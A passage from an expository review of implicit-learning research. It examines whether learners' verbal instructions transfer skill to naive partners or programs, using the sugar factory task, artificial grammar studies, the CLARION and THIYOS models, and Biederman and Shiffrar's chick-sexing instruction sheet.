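Shanks and St. John were not persuaded that any of this had to be unconscious, because someone could be aware of individual moves but unable to answer questions about a general rule. This objection is strong against Berry and Broadbent's questionnaire but weaker against Stanley and colleagues, who asked for complete instructions, which could have included as many individual moves as the learner liked. She may still have left them out because she thought a partner would want general advice.

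They also cited work by Penelope Sanderson, who studied people controlling a complex simulated transport system. As her participants' performance improved, their reports became only slightly more accurate, but the details of those reports changed a lot. The participants had started with mistaken beliefs about the system and had to revise several of them before their answers became noticeably more accurate. Something similar could explain Stanley and colleagues' delay. Learners might have been dropping wrong beliefs and changing their instructions throughout the four blocks before those instructions became good enough to help anyone.

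Slusarz and Sun built the two sources into a computer model called CLARION. One part is a neural network that gradually learns which choices succeed after which recent events. The other part tries explicit rules, starting with simple ones, and drops those that do not work well enough. The model combines the two to make a choice, with a weight of 0.8 for the network and 0.2 for the rules. To represent people who gave instructions, they raised the standard a rule had to meet, which made the model try more rules. To represent people who received the halfway rule, they put that rule into the model before training.

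With the halfway rule, the model averaged 4.07 on the sugar factory, close to the human score of 4.00. Because the network has four times the weight of the rules, a strong enough preference in the network can override a correct rule. This is one possible explanation for how people could know exactly what to do and still often do something else.

The close match is only modest support for this explanation, because Slusarz and Sun chose how to represent each condition and could have chosen differently. The model also got one comparison wrong. With the computer person, it did better with the 12 examples (5.43) than with the halfway rule (5.07), while people did better with the rule. Slusarz and Sun simulated only the learners' scores, not what they said, so the model doesn't explain the four-block delay in their instructions.

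## Where can skill be lost between the learner and the partner?

When a partner does worse than the learner whose instructions he was given, that alone does not show that she knew more than she could say. She may have left out things that she could easily have put into words. He may also have misunderstood some of what she said, or understood it and failed to use it.

Small losses of this kind add up. Suppose a learner can put 92 percent of her skill into words and mentions 92 percent of that. Her partner then understands 92 percent of what she mentions and manages to apply 92 percent of what he understands. If the losses simply multiply, he ends up with

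$$0.92 \times 0.92 \times 0.92 \times 0.92 \approx 0.72$$

of her skill. That matches the recovered share in Week 3 of the grammar experiment, with the learners' own score as the ceiling. A learner who could put only 72 percent of her skill into words, and whose partner used every word perfectly, would produce the same figure. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter needs a separate control for each step.

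### What does the learner know?

The learner may never have acquired the knowledge that her report seems to omit. Shanks and St. John discuss a task in which a signal appears in one of four positions on each trial and participants press the matching key as fast as they can. In a 1989 experiment by Willingham and colleagues, the positions followed the repeating sequence DBCACBDCBA. Over 400 trials, people who said they had noticed no sequence sped up more than people who saw random positions, so they seemed to know a sequence they could not report.

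However, B and C each occur three times in the sequence, while A and D occur only twice, and people can respond faster just by expecting the common positions. Shanks and colleagues later ran a comparison group with the same frequencies but no repeating sequence. This group sped up about as much as the people who saw the sequence and reported nothing. A learner who had picked up only these frequencies would have had no sequence to dictate to a partner, although she might have told the partner that B and C came up more often.

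The control for this step is to test the learner on items that distinguish between the things she might have learned. Servan-Schreiber and Anderson did this in 1990 with an artificial grammar. They printed the training strings in chunks, such as T PPP TX VS, and tested people on strings that broke the rules in different ways. People wrongly accepted 50 percent of strings that put familiar chunks in a forbidden order, but only 26 percent of strings that broke up the chunks. They accepted 70 percent of the valid strings they had already seen. Much of their knowledge was therefore about chunks, so a report listing the chunks would have captured much of it without resembling the grammar.

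The learner should also take this test under the same conditions as her partner. If she gets feedback and he does not, part of the gap between them may come from what she learns during the test.

### What could she put into words?

Asking a learner for instructions tests her memory hard, because she has to think of everything herself. Psychologists call this free recall, and it tends to miss things that people know. Nelson showed in 1978 that a recognition test picks up items that people failed to recall, but not vice versa. Dienes and Berry point out that people may also recall on a second attempt what they missed on the first.

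An experimenter can ask the learner for the whole report again, with no practice in between. If new partners do better with both transcripts than with the first alone, the first report left out useful things the learner could say. In the teach-aloud procedure, each learner also gave many reports, but she did ten more trials before each one, so a later report could be better because she had learned more.

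Prompts can bring out even more. In 1978, Reber and Allen asked people to justify their judgements of particular strings, and people gave a reason for 821 of 2,000 judgements (41 percent). The first two letters alone accounted for 30 percent of the reasons. The other 1,179 judgements may have been guesses, or may have relied on knowledge that people could not put into words even while looking at the string.

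In 1991, Dienes, Broadbent and Berry tested learners' knowledge without asking them to explain it. They showed people the beginning of a string, such as VXT, and asked which letters could come next. The answers revealed more knowledge than free reports did, and people who did better on this test tended to judge whole strings more accurately. An experimenter could turn each answer into an instruction, such as "M can follow VXT", and see whether it helps a partner.

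Prompting can create the awareness it is meant to measure. In an experiment on pairs of pictures, Baeyens and colleagues found that people seemed aware of 18 percent of the pairings when tested afterwards. The figure rose to 77 percent when people also had to say during training what they expected to see. Prompts should therefore come after the learner has finished the task and recorded her unprompted report.

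### What does she choose to say?

Mathews and colleagues had some evidence that learners' reports depended heavily on what they thought the experimenter wanted. They counted how many of the grammar's inconspicuous three-letter groups people reported. In Week 3, learners who had memorised strings recalled 81 to 89 percent of these groups, while learners who had looked for rules mentioned only 9 to 20 percent in their instructions.

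The rule-seekers may have known many triplets that they did not mention, so the memorisers did not necessarily know far more. When asked for rules in Week 4, the memorisers mentioned only 22 to 23 percent of the triplets. They are unlikely to have forgotten most of the triplets in a week while still practising the task, so the change in the request is a better explanation.

A learner who recalls the string SCPTVPS automatically mentions the fragments SCP, CPT, PTV, TVP and VPS, but one who is asked for rules might say only that valid strings can begin with SC. Shanks and St. John raise the possibility that people take such questions to be only about rules and assume that fragments don't count. A report might then omit most of what the learner could say, even though she is trying to be helpful.

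The count of recalled triplets may still exaggerate what the memorisers could have taught. Someone can recite SCPTVPS without realising that PTV also appears in many other valid strings, and a partner who received a list of strings would have to find the common pieces himself. It would help to ask the same learners for both strings and rules, with half giving the strings first, and to show the two kinds of transcript to different partners. The experimenter could also ask learners to include their guesses and say how sure they are of each, since people tend to hold back what they doubt.

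### What does the partner understand, and what can he use?

A comprehension check can show whether the partner understood the report. If the transcript tells him to select strings that begin with SCT, the experimenter can ask him to pick the one string that does from a small set, with the transcript in front of him and no time limit. If he chooses wrongly, he has misread the instruction. If he passes but ignores the instruction in the main test, he has trouble applying it. The check should use strings that are not in the main test and give no feedback, so that it does not teach him about the grammar.

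Giving the complete rule to other novices shows how much a verbal explanation could help anyone. In a commentary published with Shanks and St. John's article, Sam Rakover proposed telling people everything about the rule, giving them suitable conditions for using it, and seeing whether their performance changes. If it does not, a partner's low score is not evidence that the learner's report was incomplete. The halfway rule in the sugar factory task was an intermediate case because it helped people, but they still performed far below what the rule allowed.

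People may also need practice before they can act on what they know. Dienes and Berry describe a 1991 study by Berry in which watching someone else run the sugar factory did not help people run it later. In another part of the study, participants decided how many workers to hire while the experimenter typed in the numbers. They did as well as people who both decided and typed, but did relatively poorly once they had to do both themselves.

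The participants in that part of the study had made all the decisions themselves, with no instructions from anyone else, but some of their skill still did not carry over when the way of responding changed. A partner who goes from reading a transcript to running the factory faces a larger change. He could first practise following instructions for a different system, which would get him used to the procedure without teaching him how this factory behaves.

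Correct information can even hurt performance. In Berry and Broadbent's 1988 work, people who had learned to control one system did better on a similar one that followed the same hidden relationship, but they benefited less if the experimenters told them how the two were connected. A partner might likewise do worse with an accurate remark than without it.

Finally, a learner may have been paired with a poor partner. With one partner per report, an experimenter can't tell whether a low score comes from a bad report or from a partner who has trouble with the task. If the scores of partners with the same report have a standard deviation of 8 points, the average of four partners will have a standard deviation of 4. The spread among the four also gives some idea of how much the score depends on the partner.

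The highest score among several partners depends partly on luck, so it can overstate what someone could do with the report. A partner who guesses whether each of 100 strings is valid has about a 3 percent chance of getting 60 or more right. If 14 partners all guess, the chance that at least one does so is about one in three. The experimenter should test the best partner again on new strings before attributing his score to the report.

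### Two criteria for unconscious learning

Shanks and St. John set two criteria that an experiment must meet to show that people learned something without awareness. The information criterion requires the experimenter to establish that the information measured by the awareness test "is indeed the information responsible for performance changes" before claiming that people are unaware of what they have learned and what is influencing their behaviour.

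They argue that a well-known experiment by Lewicki and colleagues fails this criterion. On each of seven successive trials, a target appeared in one of four quadrants of a screen, and on the seventh it was hidden among other digits. Its position on trials 1, 3, 4 and 6 determined where it would be on trial 7. Over 4,608 of these seventh trials, people became faster at finding the target, and they slowed down when the experimenters changed the rules, but none of them could state a rule.

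The experimenters gave credit only for a complete rule, with all four earlier positions and the final one. But trial 6 alone gave some information about trial 7. For example, when trial 6 had the target in quadrant A, the chance of finding it in A or D on trial 7 was double the chance of finding it in B or C. Someone who noticed this could have become faster by searching A and D first, and the experimenters would still have classified her as unaware.

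A yoked partner would largely solve this problem. He could use "after A, try A or D first" to find the target faster, so the learner would get credit for her advice. She would also get credit for a mistaken belief that worked. In experiments in the 1950s, people said whatever words they liked and the experimenter said "umhmm" after every plural noun. They began to say more plurals but could not explain why. Dulany showed in 1961 that they thought the approval depended on naming things of the same kind. Someone who has just said "emeralds" and stays with jewels may well say "rubies" next, so a partner who followed the same advice would also produce more plurals.

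The yoked design does not fully meet the information criterion, because a learner may report a rule that works while using a different one herself. Her partner's score shows that the reported information is useful, but not that it produced her own performance.

The sensitivity criterion applies to claims that awareness and performance depend on separate systems. The experimenter must show that the awareness test is "sensitive to all of the relevant conscious knowledge". If the test misses some of it, people may have only one store of knowledge, all of it conscious, which the performance test detects better. Shanks and St. John describe two ways to meet the criterion. An experimenter can find independent reasons to believe that the awareness test detects all the relevant conscious knowledge, which is very difficult, or show that it is at least as sensitive as the performance test. The second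 is easier if both tests provide the same reminders and differ only in their instructions.

Yoked designs do not meet this criterion. The learner sees the strings when she makes a choice, but she has to dictate general instructions largely from memory. Her partner later sees strings that might have helped the learner remember more, but by then the learner cannot add to the transcript.

Shanks and St. John seem to take two views of the method. They describe the reports in the grammar experiment as "essentially uncued recall", which is unlikely to bring out everything a learner knows. Later in the article, they recommend yoked partners for control tasks and say that such procedures have proved "highly sensitive". Both can be right, because a partner can use a vague hint that a questionnaire would never have asked about, but only if the learner mentions it.

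### Are the criteria too strict?

Zoltan Dienes and Josef Perner objected that the criteria make unconscious knowledge almost impossible to find. If the awareness test has to ask for the same information with the same reminders, it is hard to imagine how knowledge could affect the performance test but not the awareness test. Keith Holyoak and Merideth Gattis made a similar complaint, and A. Charles Catania argued that a pigeon could pass equivalent tests and would then count as aware.

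In their reply, Shanks and St. John said that looser criteria would make it easier to mistake an insensitive test's result for evidence of unconscious learning. They also denied defining learning and awareness as the same thing. In their view, the two usually go together when experimenters measure both well, and an experiment could have shown otherwise.

Reed and Johnson claimed to have found a case that met both criteria. They trained people on the sequence 121342314324, in which each pair of positions determines the next one, and then switched to 123413214243. People slowed down after the switch. Learning which positions were common could not explain this, because each position occurs equally often in both sequences. Participants then scored at chance when they tried to recognise sets of three positions from the training sequence. The claim depends on that test being sensitive enough to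 detect what people consciously knew about the sequence.

Dienes and Berry largely accepted that suitable questions can bring out what people know about grammars made of letters and about simulated factories. They argued that this knowledge could still be unconscious in the sense that people may not know they have it. Knowledge is below what they call an objective threshold if people perform at chance on a direct test of it, and below a subjective threshold if they can answer correctly but do not realise that they know the answer.

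They give two signs of the second case. People meet the guessing criterion when they believe they are guessing but do better than chance. People meet the zero-correlation criterion when they are no more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

Chan reported in 1992 that people who had memorised strings judged new ones about as accurately as people who had looked for rules, but the correlation between their confidence and accuracy was only 0.20, compared with 0.54 for the rule-seekers. Dienes and colleagues found in 1995 that people did substantially better than chance on strings they thought they were guessing about. Having to produce random numbers during the test reduced accuracy only on judgements in which people had some confidence, which is some evidence that guesses and confident judgements rely on different knowledge. But the evidence is mixed. Manza and Reber found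 that people were reliably more confident when they were right, and Dienes and Berry wrote that there was not yet convincing evidence.

Their view suggests another reason a partner might fall short. A learner who thinks she is guessing has little reason to turn her guesses into instructions, even if she is often right. If someone asked for her guesses, she might be able to state them, and they might help a partner. Dienes and Berry noted that many participants in the control tasks said they relied on intuition or guesswork, but that researchers had not yet tested the subjective threshold in those tasks. Researchers running a yoked experiment could easily ask for a confidence rating with every choice.

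Arthur Reber and Bill Winter, who also defended unconscious learning, questioned the use of prompts. They argued that intensive questioning draws out knowledge that people would not normally be aware of, and pointed out that people in the teach-aloud experiments could use their knowledge well before they could explain it efficiently. On this view, a learner who eventually gives complete instructions has worked something out during the questioning, so her final report is poor evidence of what she was aware of earlier.

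They may be right about learners who improve over a long series of questions. Their explanation fits a quick, accurate answer to a first prompt less well, although even that answer might come from a feeling of familiarity. Rakover argued instead that recognition and prediction tests are just further measures of performance, and that only a verbal report gives access to private experience. If he is right, a yoked experiment begins with the right kind of evidence, but it still measures how useful the report is rather than what the learner experienced.

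### When a partner does better than the report deserves

A partner can also do well for reasons that have little to do with the report. He may already know something about the task, make lucky guesses or learn during the test.

Antonio Rizzo and Oronzo Parlangeli showed how much prior knowledge can matter in control tasks. They used the same underlying rule with four cover stories, including the sugar factory and the computer person. In a new story, designed to fit what people already knew, participants had to keep a trolley at a certain point on a slope. One participant explained that the trolley was high up on a steep part, so he had to push harder. That remark omits the rule but might still prompt a partner to use what he knows about hills. With a fourth story, about filling a tank, people did not improve with practice but did when the researchers gave them verbal instructions. The same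 transcript could seem much better or worse depending on the cover story.

Uninstructed controls help to measure these effects. They should get the same cover story, test items and number of trials as the partners, but no report. The partners' average advantage over the controls then shows how much the report helped them. In the grammar experiment, the controls did only slightly better than guessing, so neither prior knowledge nor learning from the strings alone can explain much of the partners' success.

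Without feedback, a partner can't find out which instructions work and correct the others, but he can still learn from the test items. Perruchet reported in 1994 that people could judge strings better than chance even if they had not studied any. Controls can learn this way too, but comparing the partner with them may not reveal whether the instructions made him better at noticing patterns in the test items. Comparing his first few trials with later ones would help, because he has had little chance to learn at the start.

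Swapped reports, suggested earlier, control for the possibility that any sensible instructions would help simply by giving the partner something definite to do. They should come from learners of a different grammar with the same letters and similar rules, so that partners take them as seriously as reports on the grammar being tested.

Swapping reports between learners of the same grammar tests whether a report contains anything particular to the learner who gave it. Suppose a partner tries to predict one learner's choices on a hundred strings. He matches 55 of them with no report, 76 with another learner's report and 80 with her own (invented numbers). Her report raised his score by 25 points, but 21 of those would have come from anyone's good advice about the grammar. Only the other 4 suggest that her report contains something particular to her, and an outsider who had watched her choose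 might have supplied that too.

### What a shortfall and a success allow us to conclude

If a partner performs worse than the learner, we can conclude only that he could not match her with that report under those conditions. We have stronger evidence that she could not put the missing skill into words if novices given the complete rule reach her level, partners pass a comprehension check, and further prompts add nothing useful to her report. Even this would not show that she was unaware of the missing knowledge, because she might recognise it immediately if shown it.

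If a partner succeeds, and controls with no report or a swapped one do badly, then the learner's words and the partner's prior knowledge were together enough to produce his score. Shanks and St. John would say that a learner whose partner matches her can articulate everything she knows about the task. Equal scores do not quite establish this, since she may get 75 strings right mostly from a sense of familiarity, while he gets 75 right from rules she noticed but seldom used.

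In Week 3, partners chose 4.82 fewer wrong letters per five trials than the controls, most likely because of the learners' reports. They also chose 1.87 more wrong letters than the learners, but this difference is harder to explain because it could have arisen at any step between what the learners knew and what their partners did.

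## Can a program or the experimenter stand in for the naive partner?

Removing the partner can help narrow down where skill gets lost. The experimenter turns the learner's report into explicit rules, applies them exactly as stated to the test strings, and counts how many strings they sort correctly. A low score then cannot be due to a partner forgetting part of the transcript.

Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991), in *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*, argued that human partners can distort the result in either direction. If the transcript includes whole strings or parts of them, the partner may learn from these without trying, much as the learner did, and his score will be too high because it reflects rules she never stated. If he applies her rules carelessly, his score will be too low. As evidence that people apply rules carelessly, they cited the halfway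 rule for controlling a system, which people used badly although it was nearly perfect.

### Two rules and four strings

Dienes and colleagues printed the strings they used, so we can try the method on them. Suppose a learner reports two rules: accept strings that begin with VX, and reject strings that contain RT.

| String | Begins with VX? | Contains RT? | What the rules say | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
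| VXTV | yes | no | accept | valid |
| MVRTR | no | yes | reject | invalid |
| MTTV | no | no | nothing | valid |
| VXRT | yes | yes | accept and reject | invalid |

The rules classify VXTV and MVRTR correctly. Neither rule applies to MTTV, so the experimenter counts it as half right, because a guess would be right half the time. The rules conflict on VXRT. A person would probably reject it, since a good beginning can't make up for a mistake later in the string. But the learner didn't say that, so a program needs a convention for resolving the conflict. The report scores 2.5 out of 4 if "accept" takes priority, 3.5 if "reject" does, and 3 on average if the program chooses at random.

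Of the 50 strings in the full test, the rules sort 14 correctly and three wrongly (VXX, VXRVM and VMXRXV). Neither rule applies to 31, and the rules conflict on only two (VXRT and VXRRT). Counting the 31 as half right gives 29.5 correct if the conflicting strings are accepted and 31.5 if they are rejected. The score therefore varies less, from 59 to 63 percent. But if the baseline is 50 percent and the ceiling is a learner's own score of 65 percent, the recovered share for the same report ranges from 0.60 to 0.87, depending on a convention the learner did not choose. A learner who states a hundred rules will create many more conflicts.

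These are good scores for two short rules, but rules like these are easy to find when you have the answers, which the learners did not.

### What would learners' own rules have scored?

Dienes and colleagues had 40 volunteers study strings on a screen. Half saw 20 valid strings six times, for five seconds each. The other half also saw 20 invalid strings, shown in red. Everyone then judged the 50 test strings twice and described aloud how they had decided, including any rules they were unsure of.

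The experimenters applied each person's rules to the test strings. They used only rules that clearly applied, and left out advice such as sounding out the string to see whether it makes a word. A string that no rule covered counted as half right. Three judges independently scored the reports of 20 participants and agreed closely (an intraclass correlation of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement).

People who had seen only valid strings judged 65 percent of the test strings correctly, but their stated rules would have scored 55 percent. People who had also seen invalid strings judged 60 percent correctly, and their rules would have scored 52 percent. The rules therefore recovered about a third of the first group's advantage over a 50 percent baseline, and about a fifth of the second group's.

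A score of 55 percent can arise in quite different ways. If the rules cover a fraction $c$ of the strings and are right about a fraction $a$ of those, the expected score is

$$ca + \frac{1-c}{2}$$

Rules that cover a tenth of the strings and are always right score 0.55, the same as rules that cover half of the strings and are right 60 percent of the time. The first report would give a partner very little advice, though all of it could be trusted, and the second would give plenty of advice, much of it bad.

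In a second experiment with 60 people, some participants called out random digits while they studied. Those who only studied scored 69 percent, and their rules would have scored 57. Those who also produced digits scored 62 percent, and their rules would have scored 52. Dienes and colleagues took the parallel drop as a sign that people used the same knowledge to judge the strings and to describe them, but that free description was a poor way to elicit it.

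All of these shares are far below the 72 percent that human partners recovered in the grammar experiment by Mathews and colleagues. The strict scoring may explain part of the difference, but it can't explain all of it. The learners in the grammar experiment had far more practice and many chances to give instructions, while these volunteers studied for about ten minutes and gave a single report at the end.

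The same volunteers' prompted answers about which letters could come next did much better under mechanical scoring. The volunteers had rated their confidence in each answer. To predict how a volunteer would judge a whole string, Dienes and colleagues went through it letter by letter, adding her confidence when she had allowed the letter and subtracting it when she had not. They then divided the total by the number of letters and counted the string as accepted if the result was above her average. In the first experiment, this method predicted scores of 63 and 59 percent, close to the volunteers' actual scores of 65 and 60 percent. Answers from six people who had never studied the strings predicted a score of 53 percent.

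The comparison somewhat favours the prompted answers, because the formula weighed everything a person knew about a string, including how sure she was, whereas the free reports had no such weights. Some of the gap between 55 and 63 percent may therefore reflect how the experimenters combined what people said.

### Marking the part that makes a string wrong

An experimenter can also collect reports while the learner is looking at the strings. In *A case of syntactical learning and judgment*, Dulany, Carlson and Dewey (1984) had 50 students study strings from the same grammar and then judge new ones. The students underlined the part that made a string right if they accepted it, or crossed out the part that broke the rules if they rejected it.

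The researchers treated each mark as a small rule and calculated its validity, the proportion of test strings with the marked feature that belonged in the category the student had chosen. They then compared each student's accuracy with the average validity of her marks. According to Dienes and Berry, the best-fitting line had a slope that did not differ significantly from 1 and an intercept that did not differ significantly from 0, so a student whose marks had an average validity of 0.63 would be expected to judge about 63 percent of the strings correctly. Dulany and colleagues concluded that the students had judged the strings by conscious rules. Each student had her own set of rules, which they called a correlated grammar, and many of the rules were narrow or only partly valid.

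However, the experimenter has to decide what each mark means. In *Synthetic Grammar Learning*, Perruchet and Pacteau (1990) give the example of a student who crosses out the T in MVRTR. She may think that T is never allowed, that it can't come fourth, or that it can't follow R. The choice greatly affects the rule's validity, which is the proportion of the strings it picks out that are invalid. T occurs in 29 of the 50 test strings, and 15 of those are invalid, so "no T" has a validity of 0.52. "No T in fourth place" picks out 12 strings, of which 6 are invalid, so its validity is 0.50. All four strings that contain RT are invalid, so "no T after R" has a validity of 1. The close match between marks and accuracy held only when the researchers counted a feature's position as part of the rule.

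The measure also builds in some agreement between validity and accuracy. If a student judged by feel alone and marked the whole of every string, each mark would fit only the string she made it on, so its validity would be 1 if she judged that string correctly and 0 if she did not. Her average validity would equal her accuracy exactly, although she had reported no rule. Real marks were presumably smaller, but the fewer strings a mark fits, the more the string it came from counts towards its validity. Including position increases this effect because marks then fit fewer strings.

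Reber, Allen and Regan published a critical commentary in 1985. As later researchers describe it, they objected that marking is more like recognition than like stating a rule, so unconscious knowledge could guide it. A student might feel that something is wrong with MVRTR, notice that the feeling is strongest around the T and cross it out, without having had any rule in mind when she judged the string.

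Dulany, Carlson and Dewey (1985), in *On Consciousness in Syntactic Learning and Judgment*, answered that asking people at each judgement, rather than relying on later recall, is the most valid way to find out which rules they are conscious of. They also ran computer simulations of students who judged unconsciously and then guessed at a justification. A match as close as the one they had found would occur about once in 10 billion such experiments.

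This is a good reply to the suggestion that the marks were guesses, and it makes it unlikely that built-in agreement produced the whole match. It is a weaker reply to the idea that one unconscious source produced both the judgement and the mark, because the marks would then be well informed and so would match the judgements. Shanks and St. John thought unconscious influences on tests of this general kind unlikely, but conceded that ruling them out requires a very strong assumption. They also pointed out that rejecting such tests would leave only verbal reports, which are probably not sensitive enough to show that a person lacks conscious knowledge.

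For measuring what a report can pass on, the two sides disagree less than it seems, because someone could use "reject T after R" whether or not the student had the rule in mind before she started marking. The more serious limitation is that she marked the test strings themselves, whereas a yoked partner needs advice in advance.

Perruchet and Pacteau avoided that problem by testing two groups who had studied the same strings. One group said which pairs of letters they recognised, and the other judged whole test strings. Because the first group never marked a test string, their answers could not automatically agree with the judgements. The researchers used the recognition data to simulate judgements, and the simulation did about as well as the second group, except that people were also sensitive to how strings begin and end. But the first group only had to recognise pairs, and nobody had to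 put a rule into words.

### A program that had to choose between rules

Druhan and Mathews's program THIYOS ("the ideal yoked subject") is the closest mechanical equivalent of the yoked partner. They gave it instructions from two of the learners who had practised for three weeks. It was given the same trials in the same order as the human partners, with five strings on each trial, and received each new set of instructions at the same points.

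Somebody first had to translate the transcripts into patterns that a program could match. "Choose strings that begin with SCT" became a pattern with S, C and T in the first three places and wildcards, which match any letter, in the rest. If the learner said that a string should begin with SCT *and* end in VV, that became a single rule with both conditions. If she repeated a rule, the program increased the strength of the existing rule instead of storing it again, and each repetition added less strength than the one before.

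On every trial, the program found all the rules that matched any of the five strings. It kept only a limited number of the strongest, as a rough stand-in for the limits of human attention. If these disagreed, each rule made a bid:

$$B = b\,(w_S S + w_R R + w_V V)$$

where $S$ is the rule's strength, $R$ is its specificity (how many places in the pattern are not wildcards) and $V$ is its support, the number of rules in favour of the same string. The $w$ terms set how much each of these counts, and $b$ is a constant between 0 and 1. The program chose the string with the highest bid.

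Suppose one string begins with SCT and another ends in VV, and the rules favouring them are equally strong. The SCT rule specifies more letters, so it wins if nothing else applies. If several other rules favour the string that ends in VV, they can reverse the result. This is a sensible way to settle a conflict, but it came from a general theory of learning, not from anything the learners said.

Without feedback, the program only matched the human partners, although it stored every rule from all the earlier blocks and had a reasonable way of settling conflicts. The partners worked only from the current instructions, so they may have been using something in the transcripts that the translation left out.

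When Druhan and Mathews switched feedback on, the rules that had taken part in a choice lost some strength and those that had supported a correct choice were rewarded, so reliable rules grew stronger and unreliable ones weaker. This tuning brought the program close to the learners' level by its third pass, but by then it had already been corrected twice on the same trials used to score it. The tuning may have fitted the weights to those strings rather than recovered the weights the learners had been using. A fairer test would have scored the program on new strings with the weights fixed.

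### What does a listener add?

A program has no knowledge of its own, unlike a human partner or the language models that machine-learning researchers use as receivers. It won't detect that certain letters keep appearing together, and it won't add a rule to fill a gap, as a person might even without feedback. If its conventions leave nothing to chance, the same report always gets the same score. An experimenter can also delete one rule and run the report again to measure how much that rule contributed to the score. A human partner can't be reused this way because he is no longer naive after the first run.

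But the program also can't interpret advice as listeners normally do. Suppose a learner says that good strings look like MTTVT and MTTTTV, both of which Dienes and colleagues' volunteers studied. A partner who heard this might well accept MTTTV, which is also valid, but a program that looks for exact matches could not use the advice to judge that string. Nor could it use "be suspicious of odd endings", although a person who has looked at a few dozen strings may have a fair idea of which endings are odd.

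Some human judgement remains, because someone has to write the rules. If that person knows the grammar, she may turn a vague remark into the correct rule, just as an expert who rates a report may fill in its gaps. Close agreement between judges doesn't rule this out, since they may all know the grammar and fill the same gaps. It would be safer to have the rules written by someone who has never seen the grammar, and to decide, before anyone looks at the scores, how to handle cases that no rule covers or where rules conflict.

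When a program and a human partner get similar scores from the same transcript, the partner may have used it differently, for example by misapplying several rules but making up for it by guessing what the learner meant by others. Giving the translated rules to a second group of naive partners would help separate the errors from the guessing. If this group did worse than partners with the original transcript, the translation must have dropped something that people could use. If they did worse than a program with the same rules and memory limits, they were probably having trouble applying the rules.

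## Do instructions and advice from skilled people help beginners?

The learners in the experiments so far learned their skills in a laboratory, over a few weeks at most. Someone who has done a job for decades knows far more but may find it harder to explain. Chick sexers, who sort newly hatched chicks so that egg producers don't pay to feed the males, are a well-known example. According to Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, experts say they often have no idea how they decide, and that they look at a chick's rear end and just "see" its sex.

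Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, tried to put enough of the skill of chick sexing on one page for a beginner to use. A sexer gently squeezes the chick to expose the bead, a bump about the size of a pinhead, and looks at it for about half a second. The researchers interviewed five professionals, who had sexed chicks full time for an average of 24 years. The professionals estimated that they had needed 2.4 months to reach 95 percent accuracy and 3.3 years to reach their best performance, which averaged 99.4 percent. These estimates are fairly credible because hatcheries kept careful records and paid sexers by the number of chicks they got right.

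### What one page could teach

The researchers showed 18 pictures of chicks' genitals to 36 students and faculty members with no experience of sexing chicks, told them that half the chicks were male, and asked them to judge the sex of each. One group then spent about a minute reading an instruction sheet and judged the same pictures again in a different order. The other group judged them again without instruction. Neither group was told which answers were right.

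The sheet's instructions were to find two large lobes near the bottom of the picture and look between their ends or slightly above them. In a male, the swelling there tends to look round and full, like a ball or a watermelon. In a female, it looks flat or pointed, like an upside-down pine tree. Drawings showed two examples of each sex.

The instructed group went from 60.5 percent correct to 84 percent. The other group fell from 59 percent to 54.1. The five professionals, who judged the same pictures, scored only 72 percent. If the uninstructed group's second score is the no-report baseline and the professionals' score is the ceiling, the recovered share is

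$$\frac{84 - 54.1}{72 - 54.1} = \frac{29.9}{17.9} \approx 1.67$$

Taken literally, this means that one minute of reading gave novices all of the experts' skill and two-thirds more. But the professionals' score is a poor ceiling because the pictures understate their skill. The pictures came from articles published in the early 1940s to illustrate rare and difficult types, and the professionals never missed the most common types. They also couldn't use a technique they use on live chicks, varying the pressure on an ambiguous bead and watching how its shape changes. When Biederman and Shiffrar weighted the pictures by how common each type is, the professionals' expected score rose to 84.1 percent, but the instructed novices still did better, at 89.8 percent. With a perfect score on the unweighted pictures as the ceiling, the recovered share is a more believable 0.65.

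The comparison between the two groups has some weaknesses. The groups came from different universities, one in California and one in New York State, so the sheet was not assigned at random. The results also cover only 16 uninstructed people, although half of the 36 participants would be 18. But the groups started within two points of each other, and a difference between campuses seems unlikely to explain why one group gained more than 23 points while the other's score fell.

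Even so, the novices were far from able to do the job. In the 1960s, one hatchery paid sexers one cent for each chick they got right and charged them 35 cents for each mistake, so a sexer had to be right more than 97 percent of the time to earn anything. A novice who got 89.8 percent of live chicks right would owe the hatchery about $2.67 per hundred chicks, while a professional at 99.4 percent would earn 78 cents. The novice would also have to learn how to hold and squeeze the birds, which the sheet did not cover.

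The page therefore seems to have conveyed much of what people need to know about the common types, but little of what they learn in later years of practice. The professionals said they could usually reach their best accuracy within a year but needed several more to learn all the very rare types. Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that an album of rare types might shorten those years, since trainees could study birds side by side that they would otherwise see months apart.

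### Who supplied the knowledge on the page?

The sheet was based on the expertise of Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years. The researchers asked him to circle the important part of each picture. They then examined the beads and noticed that the males' were convex while the females' were flat or concave. When they showed Carlson a sketch of the difference, he agreed that it was a good guide.

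Carlson's circles showed the researchers where to look, which was probably a large contribution. Biederman had studied the same pictures on and off for almost twenty years without finding any difference between the sexes, and all but one of the other psychologists he asked had failed too. But Carlson did not describe what to look for. The researchers found the general contrast between convex and concave in their own analysis, although some of the sexers had described males as "round" and females as "pointy", which is close to the wording on the sheet.

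The experiment therefore doesn't show how well a beginner would do with an expert's own instructions. None of the professionals remembered seeing simple diagrams during training. They had learned by sexing live birds while an expert checked their work, and they often talked about matching each bird to a "type". One said there were 45 types of each sex, and another had heard there were more than a thousand. A sexer who wrote instructions without help might have described dozens of these types and left out the general contrast, because nobody had taught the job that way.

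Comparing several versions of the sheet would have shown who contributed what. One group of novices could have received only Carlson's circles on sample pictures, another only the words "round" and "pointy", and a third whatever Carlson chose to write. The actual sheet is closer to the halfway rule that Stanley and colleagues wrote for the sugar factory than to a learner's report. The sheet helped people much more than the halfway rule did, perhaps because a picture stays still while they check it.

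Biederman and Shiffrar also seem to have worked out the contrast from the pictures they later used in the test, so the sheet may have suited those pictures unusually well. New pictures would have been a better test, but the researchers knew of no others.

Some evidence from the study suggests that the professionals used the contrast too. Before instruction, how hard novices found each picture correlated only weakly with how hard the professionals found it (0.21). Afterwards the correlation was 0.82. All five professionals also misclassified the same female, whose bead looked convex from the camera's angle. They would have had no obvious reason to share that mistake if they had been relying on something unrelated to the bead's shape. But they may also have used other cues that the pictures did not preserve.

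The paper's other example, which the researchers did not test, involves no expert. It shows outlines of seven tanks and gives the rule that a turret with a completely curved rear belongs to a Warsaw Pact tank. Readers can check that the rule correctly sorts all seven into the two sides of the Cold War. Someone who is good at finding such contrasts can write a useful instruction without being quick or experienced at the task.

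### Do the best players give the best advice?

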